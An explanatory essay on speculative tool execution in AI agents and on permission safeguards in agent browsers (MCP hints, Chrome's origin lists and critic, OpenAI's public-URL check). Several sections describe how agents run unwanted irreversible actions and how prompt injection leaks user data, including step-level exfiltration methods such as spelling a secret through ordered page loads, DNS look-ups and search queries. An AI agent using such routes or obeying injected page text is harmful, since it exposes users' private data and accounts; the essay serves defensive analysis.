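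A hit rate of 70% is optimistic. The program can reuse a result only if the guess has the same tool name and arguments as the real call. *Speculate While You Reason* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in search and customer-service tasks. For an agent built on a model with 4 billion parameters, a smaller model from the same family guessed right 18.6% of the time. The agent's own model guessed right 29.1% of the time when prompted to predict its next call. Training it both to act as the agent and to make these predictions raised this to 61.2%, and a newer model reached 66.3%.

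Hit rates are only a rough guide to the time saved, because a few slow calls account for most of the waiting. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *AOSPEC* that 17% of the calls in a set of command-line tasks took 97% of the tool time. Their system, AOSpec, cut the total time by 11.8% at the slowest model speed they considered and by 32.5% at the fastest. The savings were larger with faster models because tool calls then made up more of the total time. These figures come from replaying recorded tasks, so every method followed the same steps, which might not happen with live agents.

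*Speculative Interaction Agents* (Hooper, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports speedups of 1.3 to 1.7 times for large cloud models, with a minor loss of accuracy, and 1.6 to 2.2 times for small models. Its agent starts work while the user is still speaking, so it can exceed the simpler method's twofold limit on speedup.

Speculation can also make an agent slower. In *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted the system of Ye and colleagues to an airline customer service benchmark. With it, a task took 666 seconds on average, compared with 305 for the main model alone, and the success rate fell from 86% to 72%. The extra calls may have competed with ordinary work, since all the tests ran eight tasks at once on shared machines. The result may also reflect the adaptation more than the original system.

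### What a wrong guess can cost

Now suppose the tool makes a $50 payment. The program still guesses right 70% of the time and saves 1.4 seconds on average. In the other 30% of cases, it pays the wrong person or the wrong bill, or pays when the main model would not have paid. If none of the money comes back, the average loss is 0.3 × $50 = $15 per attempt.

Fareed (2026), in *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, proposed a method in June for deciding in dollars whether to run a step early. It calculates

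expected value = *P* × *V* − (1 − *P*) × *C*,

where *V* is the value of the time that a right guess saves and *C* is the price of the tokens that a wrong guess wastes. An operator who cares only about speed runs the step if the expected value is at least zero. One who cares only about cost requires it to be at least *C*.

In one example, Fareed values an analyst's time at $100 an hour, or about 2.8 cents a second. At that rate, the 2 seconds that a right guess saves are worth 5.6 cents. If 70% of guesses are right and a wrong one wastes one cent of tokens, the expected value is 0.7 × 5.6 − 0.3 × 1, or about 3.6 cents. Even the operator who cares only about cost would then run the read early.

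The formula gives the same 3.6 cents for the payment, because *C* covers only tokens. Adding the $50 to *C* brings the expected value down to about minus $15 and stops the payment. But the rule would still allow early payments once the guesses were good enough. At a hit rate of 99.9%, a thousand early payments would save about $55 worth of waiting and send about one $50 payment wrongly, which is a small profit under the formula. The operator might collect that profit while a customer bore the loss.

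Putting a price on a wrong guess also requires knowing the loss in advance. That is easy for a $50 payment but harder for a message sent to the wrong person or a subscription whose old price is no longer available. The program would also need thousands of recorded guesses to distinguish a hit rate of 99.9% from one of 99.5%.

Fareed therefore makes admissibility a precondition. The program applies the formula only to steps that meet at least one of these conditions:

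- The step has no side effects, because it only generates text or only reads, as with a search, a lookup or a GET request.
- The step is idempotent in a strong sense: if the guess was wrong, the corrected call overwrites what the early one wrote, as when both save a value under the same record number.
- The step's effect stays behind a commit barrier. The program keeps it as a draft, an unfinished database transaction or a message in a queue, and releases it only after checking the guess.

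A step that meets none of them must not run on a guess, however good the expected value looks. Fareed argues that the formula is correct only when a wrong guess wastes nothing but computation. Repeating the step with the right input can't recall an e-mail or reverse a charge.

This is the right order, but two of the conditions are weaker than they look. The first relies on the assumption that a GET request only reads data, which proved false with Google Web Accelerator.

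The second works only if the guess gets the right record but the wrong value. If an agent guesses that the user wants to delete file A when she wants to delete file B, the corrected call deletes B, but A stays deleted. *SPECMEM* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rejects idempotence as a test for this reason. Its test is instead whether running the call early could cause an effect outside the program that nobody can undo.

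### Which calls have to wait

Song and colleagues' system, SPECMEM, stores each user's past tool calls and uses the most similar one as its guess for the next call. Each tool's description includes a flag, safe_to_speculate, which is true if the tool only reads, or if the program can hold back its effects or compensate for them. The program may run such a tool early. It also prepares guesses for other tools, but runs them only after the main model has confirmed the call.

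An alternative is to run any tool early if the guess seems reliable enough. Song and colleagues compared the two rules in a simulation with 14 tools that had irreversible effects and 7 that did not. They gave each risky tool a severity from 1 to 10. Each run had 400 calls, 45% of them to the risky tools. The guess always repeated the user's last call to the same tool, so it was wrong whenever the user wanted something different, such as a transfer to another person. The table shows averages over five runs.

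| Rule | Wrong irreversible actions | Total severity | Early runs without irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every guess | 124 | 800 | 255 |
| Run risky tools only above a similarity of 0.7 | 40 | 255 | 244 |
| Run only tools with the safe flag | 0 | 0 | 214 |

Song and colleagues say the zero is expected, because a program that never runs risky tools early can't do harm by running them early. The simulation does measure how many correct early runs the flag prevents, which is about 41 in every 400 calls. In each of those cases, the user waits only as long as she would have without speculation.

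Recorded calls provide stronger evidence against the threshold. Some wrong guesses had similarity scores of up to 0.9995, as high as the best right guesses. With a threshold of 0.9, between 33% and 60% of the wrong guesses would still have run. The score measures how closely a new request resembles an old one, and "Send $50 to Anna" closely resembles "Send $50 to Anne" even though the recipients are different.

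The simulation also assumes that every flag is correct. If the 124 wrong actions were spread evenly over the 14 risky tools, a single tool with the wrong flag would cause about nine per run. One flag per tool is also too coarse for a tool that opens web pages, because the same flag applies to a "Details" link and a "Cancel" link. Song and colleagues recommend judging each call separately in such cases. Their example is a payment that is safe only if it carries a key that prevents a second charge, but the key wouldn't help if the first charge went to the wrong person.

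When all users shared one store of past calls, between 14% and 68% of the calls guessed for a user came from someone else's history. Running one of those calls early could send another customer's details to a tool, even if the tool only reads data. SPECMEM mainly uses a separate store for each user.

SpecAgent, built by Wang and colleagues, lets a weak model (4 billion parameters) work ahead for several steps at a time before a strong model (397 billion) checks them. The weak model runs read-only tools as it goes, so each step builds on real results. When it proposes an action that would change something, the program holds that action, and the strong model reviews all the steps since the last check. The strong model keeps the steps before the first bad one and replaces that one. If it accepts them all, the program carries out the held action.

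SpecAgent saves time because the strong model reads the weak model's steps in one pass and writes only a short verdict. On the airline tasks, it matched the strong model's success rate of 86.0% and took 126 seconds per task instead of 305. On the retail tasks, it solved 87.7%, compared with the strong model's 88.6%, in about half the time. On AutomationBench, a harder set of business tasks, the weak model alone solved 6.8% and the strong model alone solved 15.2%, and SpecAgent closed only 44% of that gap.

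On the account page, the weak model could read the details of all five subscriptions without supervision. If it then proposed to cancel the one that was cheapest to leave, the strong model could reject the proposal because the user had asked only for a comparison. But if the weak model makes a certain number of reads in a row, six in the customer-service tests, the program accepts them without review. Wang and colleagues justify this by saying that the program can delete a wrong read from the agent's history. If one of those reads was a GET that ended a subscription, deleting it would remove the record of the cancellation but would not restore the subscription.

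Hooper and colleagues also hold back writes, but they do so because the user may not have finished her request. Suppose she says, "Cancel my newspaper subscription. No, wait, just pause it." The agent may have prepared the cancellation by the end of the first sentence. The program holds it so that the model can change or remove it when the second sentence arrives. Read-only tools run immediately. If a correction makes a result useless, the program discards it unless the model has already received it.

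The held calls run at a commit point, once the user's last words have arrived and the model has stopped revising its earlier calls, either by moving on to a new one or by pausing. The idea comes from processors, which also work ahead but keep writes to memory in a buffer until the instruction is certain to be needed. The user has finished speaking by the commit point, but she may not want everything the agent inferred from what she said.

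All of these programs need to know which tools write data. Hooper and colleagues sorted theirs by hand, which is feasible for a benchmark with a fixed set of tools. A real agent may encounter tools that neither its developer nor its user has seen, and then it has to rely on someone else's label.

### Who labels a tool as read-only

Many companies offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. The company's server lists its tools, and the client, the program around the model, chooses among them. Since a March 2025 revision of the protocol, a server can attach four hints to each tool. Model Context Protocol (2026), a post on the project's blog, explains the hints and lists what a client should assume if one is missing.

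| Hint | What it tells the client | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | No |
| destructiveHint | Whether its changes may destroy something, rather than only add to it | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Whether the client can safely repeat the same call | No |
| openWorldHint | Whether the tool reaches outside systems | Yes |

The server's developer writes these hints, so the company whose tool might do the damage also describes how dangerous it is. Reviewers of the original proposal saw this problem, and Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it couldn't trust. The specification calls every property a hint and requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the documentation for the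 protocol's C# toolkit, gives a stricter rule that clients should never decide whether to use a tool on the basis of hints from an untrusted server.

Under the protocol, each client decides which servers to trust. According to the Model Context Protocol post, most clients trust any server the user has installed. That is a weak reason to run a server's tools on a guess, because the user may have installed a server with twenty tools to use just one harmless one.

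A client that follows the cautious defaults treats a tool without hints as one that writes, and never runs it early. However, many servers provide no hints, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. A developer who wants a fast agent has a reason to relax them, since otherwise most of its tools might be too risky to run early.

Only readOnlyHint helps much in deciding whether a tool call is safe to run speculatively. A developer could reasonably set destructiveHint to false for a tool that sends e-mail or places orders, since these actions add something and destroy nothing, but neither is safe to run on a guess. The idempotentHint annotation helps a client decide whether to retry a failed call, but an unwanted call does its harm the first time it runs.

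Even a truthful hint describes the whole tool rather than a particular call, so it is as coarse as SPECMEM's flag for tools that open web pages. A working group with members from Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies is considering whether the client should evaluate some hints at each call, which might help with such tools. The post also warns that hints are not enforced. A server can declare a tool read-only and still delete the user's files, so a guarantee has to come from network controls or a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what a program can reach.

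WebMCP brings the same idea to web pages. It lets a site offer its functions as tools to an agent in the browser, so the agent doesn't have to work out which button to press. The subscription service could register one tool that returns the fee for leaving and another that ends the subscription. According to notes by a W3C Community Group, Google's Chrome team released an early preview on 10 February 2026. WebMCP is a community group draft, not a W3C standard. The group warns in the notes that the current design may become effectively permanent once browsers and sites have built on it.

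A spring 2026 draft of the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* had only one hint about side effects, readOnlyHint, which was false unless the site set it. According to the draft, the hint can help agents decide when a tool is safe to call. The draft had no rule like MCP's about untrusted servers, and its security and privacy section was still empty. It also defined a function that could let a tool ask the user a question, such as whether she really wants to cancel, but the function's steps were still missing.

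Chromium (2026), the open-source project behind Chrome, lists three properties for WebMCP tools in its interface for developers: whether the tool is read-only, whether its output may contain untrusted content, and whether the site declared it with an "autosubmit" attribute. That attribute presumably lets the agent send a form without the user pressing the button. None of the three properties distinguishes destructive changes from harmless ones.

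A readOnlyHint label in WebMCP is still better evidence than a GET that a call changes nothing. Sites use GET links out of habit, but a developer has to set the label deliberately, and an agent can refuse to run tools without it. However, the site offering the tool sets the label. The user of an MCP client at least chose to install the server, whereas a web page can offer tools to any agent that opens it. A dishonest shop could label its "preview the premium plan" tool as read-only and have it start a paid trial. A shop could also mislabel a tool by mistake, overlooking that its fee calculator also notifies the sales department that the customer is thinking of leaving.

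A read-only label also says nothing about what the call reveals, since even a true read sends its arguments to the site.

### Running steps on copies

If the program can't rely on labels, it can give each guess its own copy of the files to change. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents, which often spend minutes waiting for a test to finish. Each guess runs in a copy-on-write layer, which shares the original files and copies a file only when the guess changes it.

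When the main model later asks for the same step, the program checks four things before it accepts the early result:

- whether the guessed call is the one the main model now wants
- whether the files that the step read are still the current versions
- whether the output has the form that the tool's rules require
- whether the changes it made can still go into the real files

If all four checks pass, the program commits the step by copying its changes into the real files and giving its output to the main model. Steps may run in any order, but they commit in the order the main model requests them. If a check fails, the program deletes the layer and runs the step again normally.

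Suppose the program checks a file for errors while the main model is still working on its next edit. If that edit changes the file, the version number no longer matches, so the program discards the outdated result and loses only the computing time.

TomasuLLM was 1.27 to 1.35 times as fast as ordinary execution on three sets of programming tasks. In an audit of 4,010 checks, Yu and colleagues found no case where the program had accepted a result it should have rejected. If the checks are independent, the true rate of such errors is probably below about 1 in 1,300.

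TomasuLLM treats a step as a barrier, which never runs early, if it can't trace what the step reads or if the step's effects are irreversible. Barriers include restarting a service and handing in the finished work. The program also blocks effects that it can't postpone, such as sending data over the network.

AOSpec also uses copies, but its check is simpler. It accepts an early result only if the main model issues exactly the same action and the files are in exactly the same state as when the copy began. Any committed change to the files therefore makes all older copies useless, while TomasuLLM rejects only the steps that read a changed file. But AOSpec doesn't need to trace what each step read, because it checks the files by comparing one number that identifies the whole set.

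This number covers only the files. Chen and colleagues exclude all other inputs and effects, and they don't speculate on a step whose effects they can't isolate. AOSpec could therefore repeat a build or a test safely, but matching files wouldn't show that a website was in the same state as before.

*Planarian* is designed for recovery and exploration rather than speed. It saves the agent's files and running programs together, including the programs' memory, and can later restore that state or start several branches from it. This added 1% to 3% to the time taken by system and database administration tasks. After restoring an earlier state, it also gives the agent an account of what happened in the abandoned attempt, because otherwise the agent might rely on a file that no longer exists or repeat a mistake.

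With these methods, a program can undo many changes on its own machine. It can restore a deleted file, remove a faulty installation or return a running program to an earlier state. It can do this because it controls the machine and can copy whatever is on it.

### State on another company's server

Such copies are of little use to a web agent, because it can't open a page without sending a request over the network. If TomasuLLM's rule applied to that request, the program would block it and there would be no early result. If the program let it through, the subscription service might act on it and cancel the subscription. Deleting the local layer afterwards would remove the agent's copy of the page but wouldn't restore the subscription.

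Copying the browser doesn't help either, because the copy would reach the same account, like *WebOperator*'s parallel tab.

*Planarian* describes a program that can roll back an agent's changes to remote data as well as local files. The program can't save remote data as it saves local files, because the agent can see or change that data only through requests the provider accepts. Instead, it passes the agent's MCP requests through a proxy, which records for each supported request a compensating action that would reverse it. For a database, the proxy stores the old contents of each row in the same transaction that changes them. To roll back, the program restores the local files and then sends the compensating actions.

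A compensating action can undo only what the provider allows. If the agent creates a calendar event by mistake, deleting the event empties the slot, but the guests may already have received the invitation. Other people can also act on the wrong state before the program reverses it. If the agent mistakenly holds the last seat on a flight, another customer may see a full flight and book elsewhere.

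The agent can't avoid this by making its own copy of the provider's server. It receives only the pages and results the server sends, not the database or the code that controls what "Cancel" does. A program could imitate the server from the pages it has seen, but it would be another world model, also built without access to the database or code. Even an exact copy would soon be out of date, because other customers keep changing the original. And if the copy could charge a card or send an e-mail, experimenting on it would no longer be harmless.

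The provider can build the commit barrier itself. A cancellation tool could return the fee and a reference number on the first call, and end the subscription only after a second call with that number. This would meet Fareed's third condition. An agent could make the first call for all five subscriptions, even on a guess, and let the reference numbers expire. A company that profits when customers find it hard to leave may be reluctant to offer such a tool.

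## Permission rules in agent browsers since December 2025

An agent opens pages and presses buttons through a browser, so the browser can enforce limits even on sites whose owners have built none. Google published a design for such limits in Chrome in December 2025, and OpenAI described a narrower check on links in January 2026. Both companies wrote their rules mainly to counter prompt injection. The subscription example involves no attacker, only a link whose effect the agent can't see. The rules still offer some protection in that case, but how much depends on the link.

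### Chrome's two lists of sites

Browsers normally stop scripts on one origin from reading another origin's pages. An agent can get around this separation by reading something on one site and typing it into another. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google planned to restore the separation for its Gemini-based Chrome agent.

For each task, Chrome would keep two lists of origins. The model may see content from read-only origins, and the agent may also click and type on read-writable ones. Chrome hides everything else from the model, including frames from unlisted origins inside a visible page, so the user may see a banner advertisement that the model does not. The agent may send what it has read only to read-writable origins.

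Suppose the user's agent uses a price comparison site and the sites of her five providers. The comparison site could be read-only and the providers' sites read-writable, while her webmail would be on neither list. If a review on the comparison site contained hidden instructions to read her mail, Chrome would keep the mail from the model.

A gating function decides which origins are relevant to the task. The planner, the model that reads pages and proposes each step, can request a new origin but can't add it to a list. The gating function receives no untrusted page content, so text on a malicious page can't influence it directly.

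Sorting by origin works well against data leaks, because leaked data has to be sent to some origin. It is too coarse for side effects within one site, where "Details" and "Cancel" share an origin. If the provider were on the read-only list, the agent couldn't press a "Cancel" button, but it might still load the address behind a "Cancel" link, because agents read by loading pages. Parker doesn't discuss page loads that change something.

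### The critic and the pauses

After the planner proposes an action, a second model, called the User Alignment Critic, approves or rejects it based on whether it serves the user's stated goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action, not the page's unfiltered content. If it rejects the action, it sends feedback and the planner tries again. After repeated failures, the planner can hand control back to the user.

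Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context than the planner, but argues that it also has a simpler job. On the account page, the critic might reject a click on "Cancel" because the user asked only for a comparison. This would protect her subscription on a site that cancels at once, but would stop the agent from finding the answer on a site that shows the fee first. Even if the page explained what the click does, the critic couldn't read the explanation. Its decision also depends heavily on what the metadata contains, which Parker doesn't specify. A critic that sees the link's label has more information than one that sees only the address.

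Chrome has a separate rule for addresses that the model writes itself. Because such an address could contain private data, Chrome allows only known, public ones. This check is deterministic, so a page cannot bypass it by manipulating the model.

Some triggers for confirmation are also fixed. Chrome asks the user before the agent opens a site on a list of sensitive sites, such as banks and sites with personal medical information. It also asks before the agent signs in with a password from Google Password Manager, and the model never has direct access to the password. Other triggers depend on a model's judgment. Before a purchase, a payment, a message or another consequential action, the agent "will try to pause" and get permission or ask the user to take the step themselves.

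Neither fixed trigger is likely to help the user with the subscriptions, because a newspaper's site is probably not on the sensitive list and she is already signed in. Ending a subscription surely counts as consequential, but the agent has to recognise in advance that this "Cancel" link will end one. The protection therefore depends on the same kind of prediction as the guardrails discussed earlier, made without knowing what the server will do.

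### What Chrome has shipped since

When Parker's post appeared, Google had implemented only a simpler version that tracked the read-writable list. It planned to adjust the gating after seeing how it affected users' tasks.

The agent itself, called auto browse, launched on 28 January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). Google intended it for tasks very close to the running example. The Decoder's *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips* lists managing subscriptions among them, and notes that the agent should also work on sites that require a login. By October, Google had enabled it for paying subscribers in India on desktop and Android, as Kanchwala reports in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*

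Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, summarised the safeguards in August for companies that use Chrome. He describes the critic, the limit to origins relevant to the task, and pauses before the agent finalises a contract, submits a financial transaction or sends a mass e-mail. He doesn't mention a separate read-only list, though a product announcement might omit it.

The browser's source code is more specific. In an undated copy from Chromium (2025), the program goes through these checks when the agent is about to load a page:

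1. If a company's policy explicitly allows or blocks the address, the program follows the policy.
2. Otherwise, it consults a safety list, which can also allow or block the address.
3. If neither has an entry and the new page has the same origin as the current one, the page loads.
4. If the origin is different, the program checks whether the site is sensitive. If it is, and the user hasn't already approved it, the program asks her or blocks the page, depending on a setting.
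5. If the site isn't sensitive but is new to the task, the program can ask Google's server or the user for approval.

Under the third rule, an agent can go from "Details" to "Cancel" without a check at this gate, unless a policy or the safety list covers the address. The critic may still reject the step. Under the fifth rule, the program submits only the new page's origin for approval, so whoever decides can't tell an article from a sign-out address on the same site.

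The program applies a stricter rule to prerendering. If the browser is about to prerender a page from a sensitive site, or from an origin the agent doesn't have permission for yet, the program drops the page without asking. But it treats a prerender within the same origin like an ordinary page load and allows it.

A file of default settings from Chromium (2025) turns on the question about sensitive sites and turns off the approval of new origins. With these defaults, the agent can open any new site that is neither sensitive nor blocked. Chromium's comments describe a "dark launch" mode, in which the browser checks a new origin with the server but only logs the reply. Google can override the defaults in trials, so a particular user may have different checks.

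Another file from Chromium (2025) has a function for adding writable origins but none for read-only ones. This matches the first version that Parker described. The read-only list may exist elsewhere in the code or on Google's servers, but neither these files nor Berschadski's account shows that it has shipped.

Google tests the agent on simulated copies of websites rather than on real accounts. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes thousands of these copies in a sealed environment that intercepts the agent's requests, so the agent can use real addresses without reaching the real sites. The Chrome team calls testing on the public web irresponsible because agents can do harm there, and it wants to prevent side effects from carrying over between tests. Such tests can reveal a dangerous "Cancel" link only if a simulated site contains one.

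### OpenAI's link check

OpenAI's check is meant to stop an agent from leaking private data in a web address, as described at the start. OpenAI gives two reasons why a list of trusted sites fails to prevent this. Many reputable sites have redirects, so a link can begin on a trusted site and end on the attacker's. A list short enough to be safe would also produce frequent warnings, which people could learn to click through.

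OpenAI therefore checks whether the exact address was already public. A crawler with no access to users' conversations or accounts builds an index of addresses it finds on the open web. When an agent is about to fetch an address automatically, the program checks the index for that address. If it is there, the agent can load the page. Otherwise, the program tells the agent to try another site, or warns the user that the link is unverified and may include information from their conversation.

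Suppose a malicious page contains instructions for the agent to open "attacker.example/?renewal=14-march", filling in the renewal date from the user's account. The crawler is very unlikely to have found that address before, because the attacker didn't know the date. The attacker's home page may well be in the index, but the whole address has to match.

OpenAI published the details in a technical paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. A security researcher who reported the leak to OpenAI in 2023 discusses the paper in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. OpenAI introduced an early version of the check in December 2023, but the macOS and iOS apps didn't have it, and the researcher found ways around it. He understands that ChatGPT also treats an address as safe for the rest of the session if the user typed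 it into the chat.

The paper describes one remaining leak. An attacker can assign each letter and digit to one of 36 ordinary public pages, then get the agent to open the pages in an order that spells out a secret. Each address passes the check because none contains private data. A 16-digit card number would take 16 page loads, or four if the attacker used 10,000 public pages, one for each four-digit combination.

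Embrace The Red suggests that the agent load each address only once per session, or reuse a stored copy. This would stop an attacker from signalling "7" twice with the same page. But with more work, an attacker could get around the limit by preparing a separate set of ten pages for each position in the card number. That takes 160 pages, which many blogs have, and it works even if the requests arrive out of order.

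*ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, a news report from January 2026, describes ZombieAgent, an attack that researchers carried out against ChatGPT by supplying addresses that differed only in their last letter or digit. OpenAI responded by restricting which links from e-mails ChatGPT could open, for example to those in a well-known public index.

*The Framing Gap* (2026), published in August, suggests that ChatGPT resists at least some attacks well. The attacks used text written to make models reveal a secret they had been instructed to protect. They worked in up to 100% of trials on a model accessed directly through OpenAI's programming interface, but in none of 48 valid trials on ChatGPT. If the trials were independent, the true success rate for those attacks on ChatGPT is probably below about 6%. The researchers couldn't see ChatGPT's internal workings, so they don't attribute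 the result to the link check or any other specific safeguard.

The check also can't help when another program opens the link. Many messaging apps fetch an address as soon as it appears in a message, to show a preview, so an agent can trigger the fetch just by writing the address. Willison (2024) described how a chatbot in Slack could leak private data this way, and passed on the advice that apps can tell Slack not to preview their links. In February 2026 the security firm PromptArmor reported that OpenClaw, an agent that people can use through messaging apps, was still exposed to this kind of leak by default on Telegram.

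OpenAI claims only that the check keeps an agent from quietly leaking user-specific data through a page's address. It doesn't promise that the page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions, or that browsing is safe in every sense. The check also isn't meant to determine whether loading the page changes something on the site.

### Visiting without clicking

Besides its Cloud browser, OpenAI offers a Chrome extension that works in the user's own tabs, so it has access to sites where the user is already signed in. According to Digital Matters' *The ChatGPT Chrome Extension Now Acts on Your Tabs* (2026), it can fill in forms and send messages in those tabs.

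Google's engineers proposed more detailed permissions in November 2026, this time for agents from any developer. Many of these agents control a browser through automation protocols such as WebDriver BiDi, originally designed for tasks like testing websites. Infobae's *Google prepara nuevas restricciones para frenar a los agentes de IA* (2026) explains that such an agent can currently get broad control of the browser, and that its developer usually sets the limits.

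Under the proposal, an agent would start with restricted permissions and ask for more. The user or the browser could let it visit a site without letting it press buttons or type. According to Qué!'s *Google le pone correa a los agentes IA de Chrome* (2026), running scripts would also need permission. The user could withdraw a permission during the task, and Chrome might mark the tabs the agent controls.

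TecnoAndroid's *Chrome studia permessi per agenti AI* points out that the browser would enforce these limits even if the agent acted as if it had permission. This is an advantage over instructions to the model, which a malicious page can try to override.

The permissions would still cover types of action rather than their effects. Infobae notes that once an agent is allowed to click on a page, the browser might not distinguish a button that moves to the next page from one that deletes something. The proposal does not specify what the permission dialog would look like or how finely users could set each permission. It is a plan for a prototype and has no release date.

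### Four links under these rules

An agent with permission to visit pages but not to click can still load an address. The table compares how this permission and the public-address check would treat four links. The results are inferred from the published rules and have not been tested. They assume that the agent works in the user's signed-in browser and that each site acts on a GET request.

| Link | What opening it may do | Visits allowed, clicks banned | Public-address check |
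|---|---|---|---|
| Public article | Usually nothing lasting | Page loads | Page loads if the crawler has seen it |
| Personal unsubscribe link | End a mailing | Page loads | Agent stops, or the user sees a warning |
| General sign-out address | End the user's session | Page loads | Page may load |
| Add-to-cart address | Put a product in the cart | Page loads | Page probably loads |

The ban on clicking makes no difference to any of them. It would stop the agent from pressing a "Sign out" button, but the browser sends the same request if the agent goes directly to the address of a "Sign out" link.

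The public-address check stops the unsubscribe link because the link's address contains a key that belongs to one recipient. But ChatGPT may treat the link as safe if the user pastes it into the chat to ask what it is. A crawler might also find a personal link in a public list of addresses. *The Silent Spill* (2026) measures the leak of personal links into such lists.

OpenAI's warning could also mislead the user in this case, because it is about whether she trusts the site with information from her conversation. She may well trust a newsletter she signed up for, open the link, and unsubscribe without meaning to.

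A general sign-out address is the same for everyone, so it reveals nothing about the user. The crawler may have found it on a public page, and if so, the check lets it through. The crawler is even more likely to have found an add-to-cart address, because shops show these links to visitors who haven't signed in. These addresses affect the user's account through her cookies, which are not part of the check.

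Whether the check stops an agent from fetching a "Cancel" link also depends on whether the address appears on a public page. An address such as "/subscriptions/17/cancel" appears only behind the sign-in, so the check would probably block it. But a provider might use "/account/cancel" for all customers and rely on the cookie to identify the subscription. If the provider's public help page links to that address, the crawler may have recorded it, and the check would then let the agent fetch it and end the subscription.

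Chrome's version of the check covers addresses that the model writes, but presumably not links that the agent clicks on a page. A browser could hardly apply it to every click, because almost no page of a signed-in account is public, and the agent would have to stop at each one. Under the default settings described above, Chrome's navigation gate would also let all four links through, unless the site is sensitive or a list blocks the address.

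The remaining safeguards, the critic and the pauses, might stop the agent from signing out or unsubscribing during a price comparison if the description of the action makes clear what it does. An add-to-cart link seems less likely to cause a pause. In one of Parker's illustrations, the agent adds T-shirts to a cart on the user's instructions and asks for help only at the payment page. This is sensible when the user wants T-shirts, and an unwanted item is easy to remove from a cart.

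A fetcher that sends no cookies would do better if it also applied the public-address check, which would block the unsubscribe link but still let it load the article. It could open the sign-out and add-to-cart addresses without affecting the user's session or cart, but it couldn't read her account page, which contains most of what she wants to know.

### Trail of Bits on missing isolation

The security firm Trail of Bits thinks agent browsers should accept that trade-off for now. Its researchers attacked several agent browsers and published the results in January 2026. They did not name the products because the makers declined coordinated disclosure. The firm's *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* traces the weaknesses to one cause, the agent's automatic use of cookies from the user's own browsing.

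In one attack, a malicious page contained an e-mail sign-in link for the attacker's own account on some site. When the user asked for a summary of the page, the agent opened the link and silently signed her in to that account. She might then enter private information there, believing the account was hers. A ban on clicking and typing wouldn't have stopped the attack, because the agent only had to open an address. The public-address check probably would have, if the browser applied it to links found on pages, since a fresh sign-in link is unlikely to be in an index.

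Another attack got past a list of trusted sites. The agent read a name from a site where the user was signed in, then tried to open an address like "john.wikipedia.org". A browser has to look up a site's name before contacting it, even if the site doesn't exist, so anyone who can watch unencrypted look-ups sees "john". The researchers also leaked data by having the agent search Google for it along with rare words, because a site owner can monitor searches containing those words in Google's search statistics. A check that accepts only exact public addresses should reject both requests if it also covers the agent's search tool.

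As a short-term measure, Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's cookies, history or stored data. The user would sign in again there when a task needs an account. Trail of Bits admits that this removes much of the convenience that makes agent browsers attractive. The user with five subscriptions would have to sign in five times, but a mistake could then affect only those five accounts, not her bank.

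For the longer term, they propose extending the same-origin policy, the rule that keeps sites' data apart, to the agent's conversation. The browser would record the origin of each page or file the agent has read:

- If the agent has read nothing yet, it may make any request.
- If it has read from one origin, it may send requests only to that origin.
- If it has read from several, it may send no requests at all, because nobody can tell which of them influenced the model.

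This would have blocked the sign-in attack, in which a page on one site led the agent to another. But it would also prevent the comparison, because after reading the first provider's account page, the agent could make requests only to that provider. It would need a separate conversation for each of the five providers, and a trusted program or the user would have to combine the answers.

Chrome's origin lists address the same problem less strictly. They let an agent work across several sites if each is relevant to the task, which makes the comparison possible but relies on a model to judge relevance. Berschadski presents access to the user's signed-in work as an advantage of agents in the browser. Chrome also labels the pages in the user's history that the agent opened in the background. This partly addresses another of the Trail of Bits attacks, in which an agent filled the history with illegal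 sites.

Neither approach prevents side effects within a permitted site. Under the rule proposed by Trail of Bits, an agent that has read only the provider's pages may send the provider any request, including the one sent by clicking "Cancel". In Cyber Security 360's *Con l’architettura agentica di Chrome Enterprise il browser è un'altra cosa*, Nunzio Fiore, head of Memori, which sells software for managing agents, describes the wider danger as a tool that was authorised to read and has learned to write. That description fits an agent that opens a GET link on a site it is only permitted to read.

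### Should sites signal limits?

The site's developer knows what "Cancel" does, so the site could warn the agent. W3C's *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025), the draft minutes of a November 2025 session, records a debate about this idea. A site might mark a button as sensitive or a block of reviews as untrusted, and the browser or agent would take the mark into account.

Several participants doubted that sites would use such marks honestly, and the browser has no way to check whether they do. One web developer said that a publisher opposed to crawling would want to mark all its content as untrusted and all its advertisements as trusted. Another participant imagined a shop that marks its real price as unsafe and offers agents a "safe" button with a higher price.

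A participant writing as "mnot", presumably the Mark Nottingham who had defended safe GETs in 2005, thought the marks would still do more good than harm. He reasoned that a list of a site's dangerous functions helps a defender, who has to protect them all, more than an attacker, who needs only one and can find it without help. He also saw no problem with a mark that only steers an agent away from something. The objection was that a site could use such a mark to keep the agent from information the user wants.

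Subscription services could have both motives. Marking "Cancel" as sensitive is accurate, since the link may end a subscription, but the provider also benefits if agents then avoid the link. An agent could respond to the mark by asking the user whether to continue instead of giving up. This would take the user a moment, and the provider couldn't use the mark to block cancellations. However, one participant warned that sites would abuse a signal that makes agents ask the user, and another called confirmation fatigue the biggest problem with keeping people involved.

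Others thought the agent should do this work. One compared the situation to letting an untrusted person make decisions, and concluded that much of the problem called for better-behaved agents. Another pointed out that an accessibility agent might have to ignore a "sensitive data" mark to help its user at all. Sites can already use robots.txt as one such signal, but some agents ignore it.

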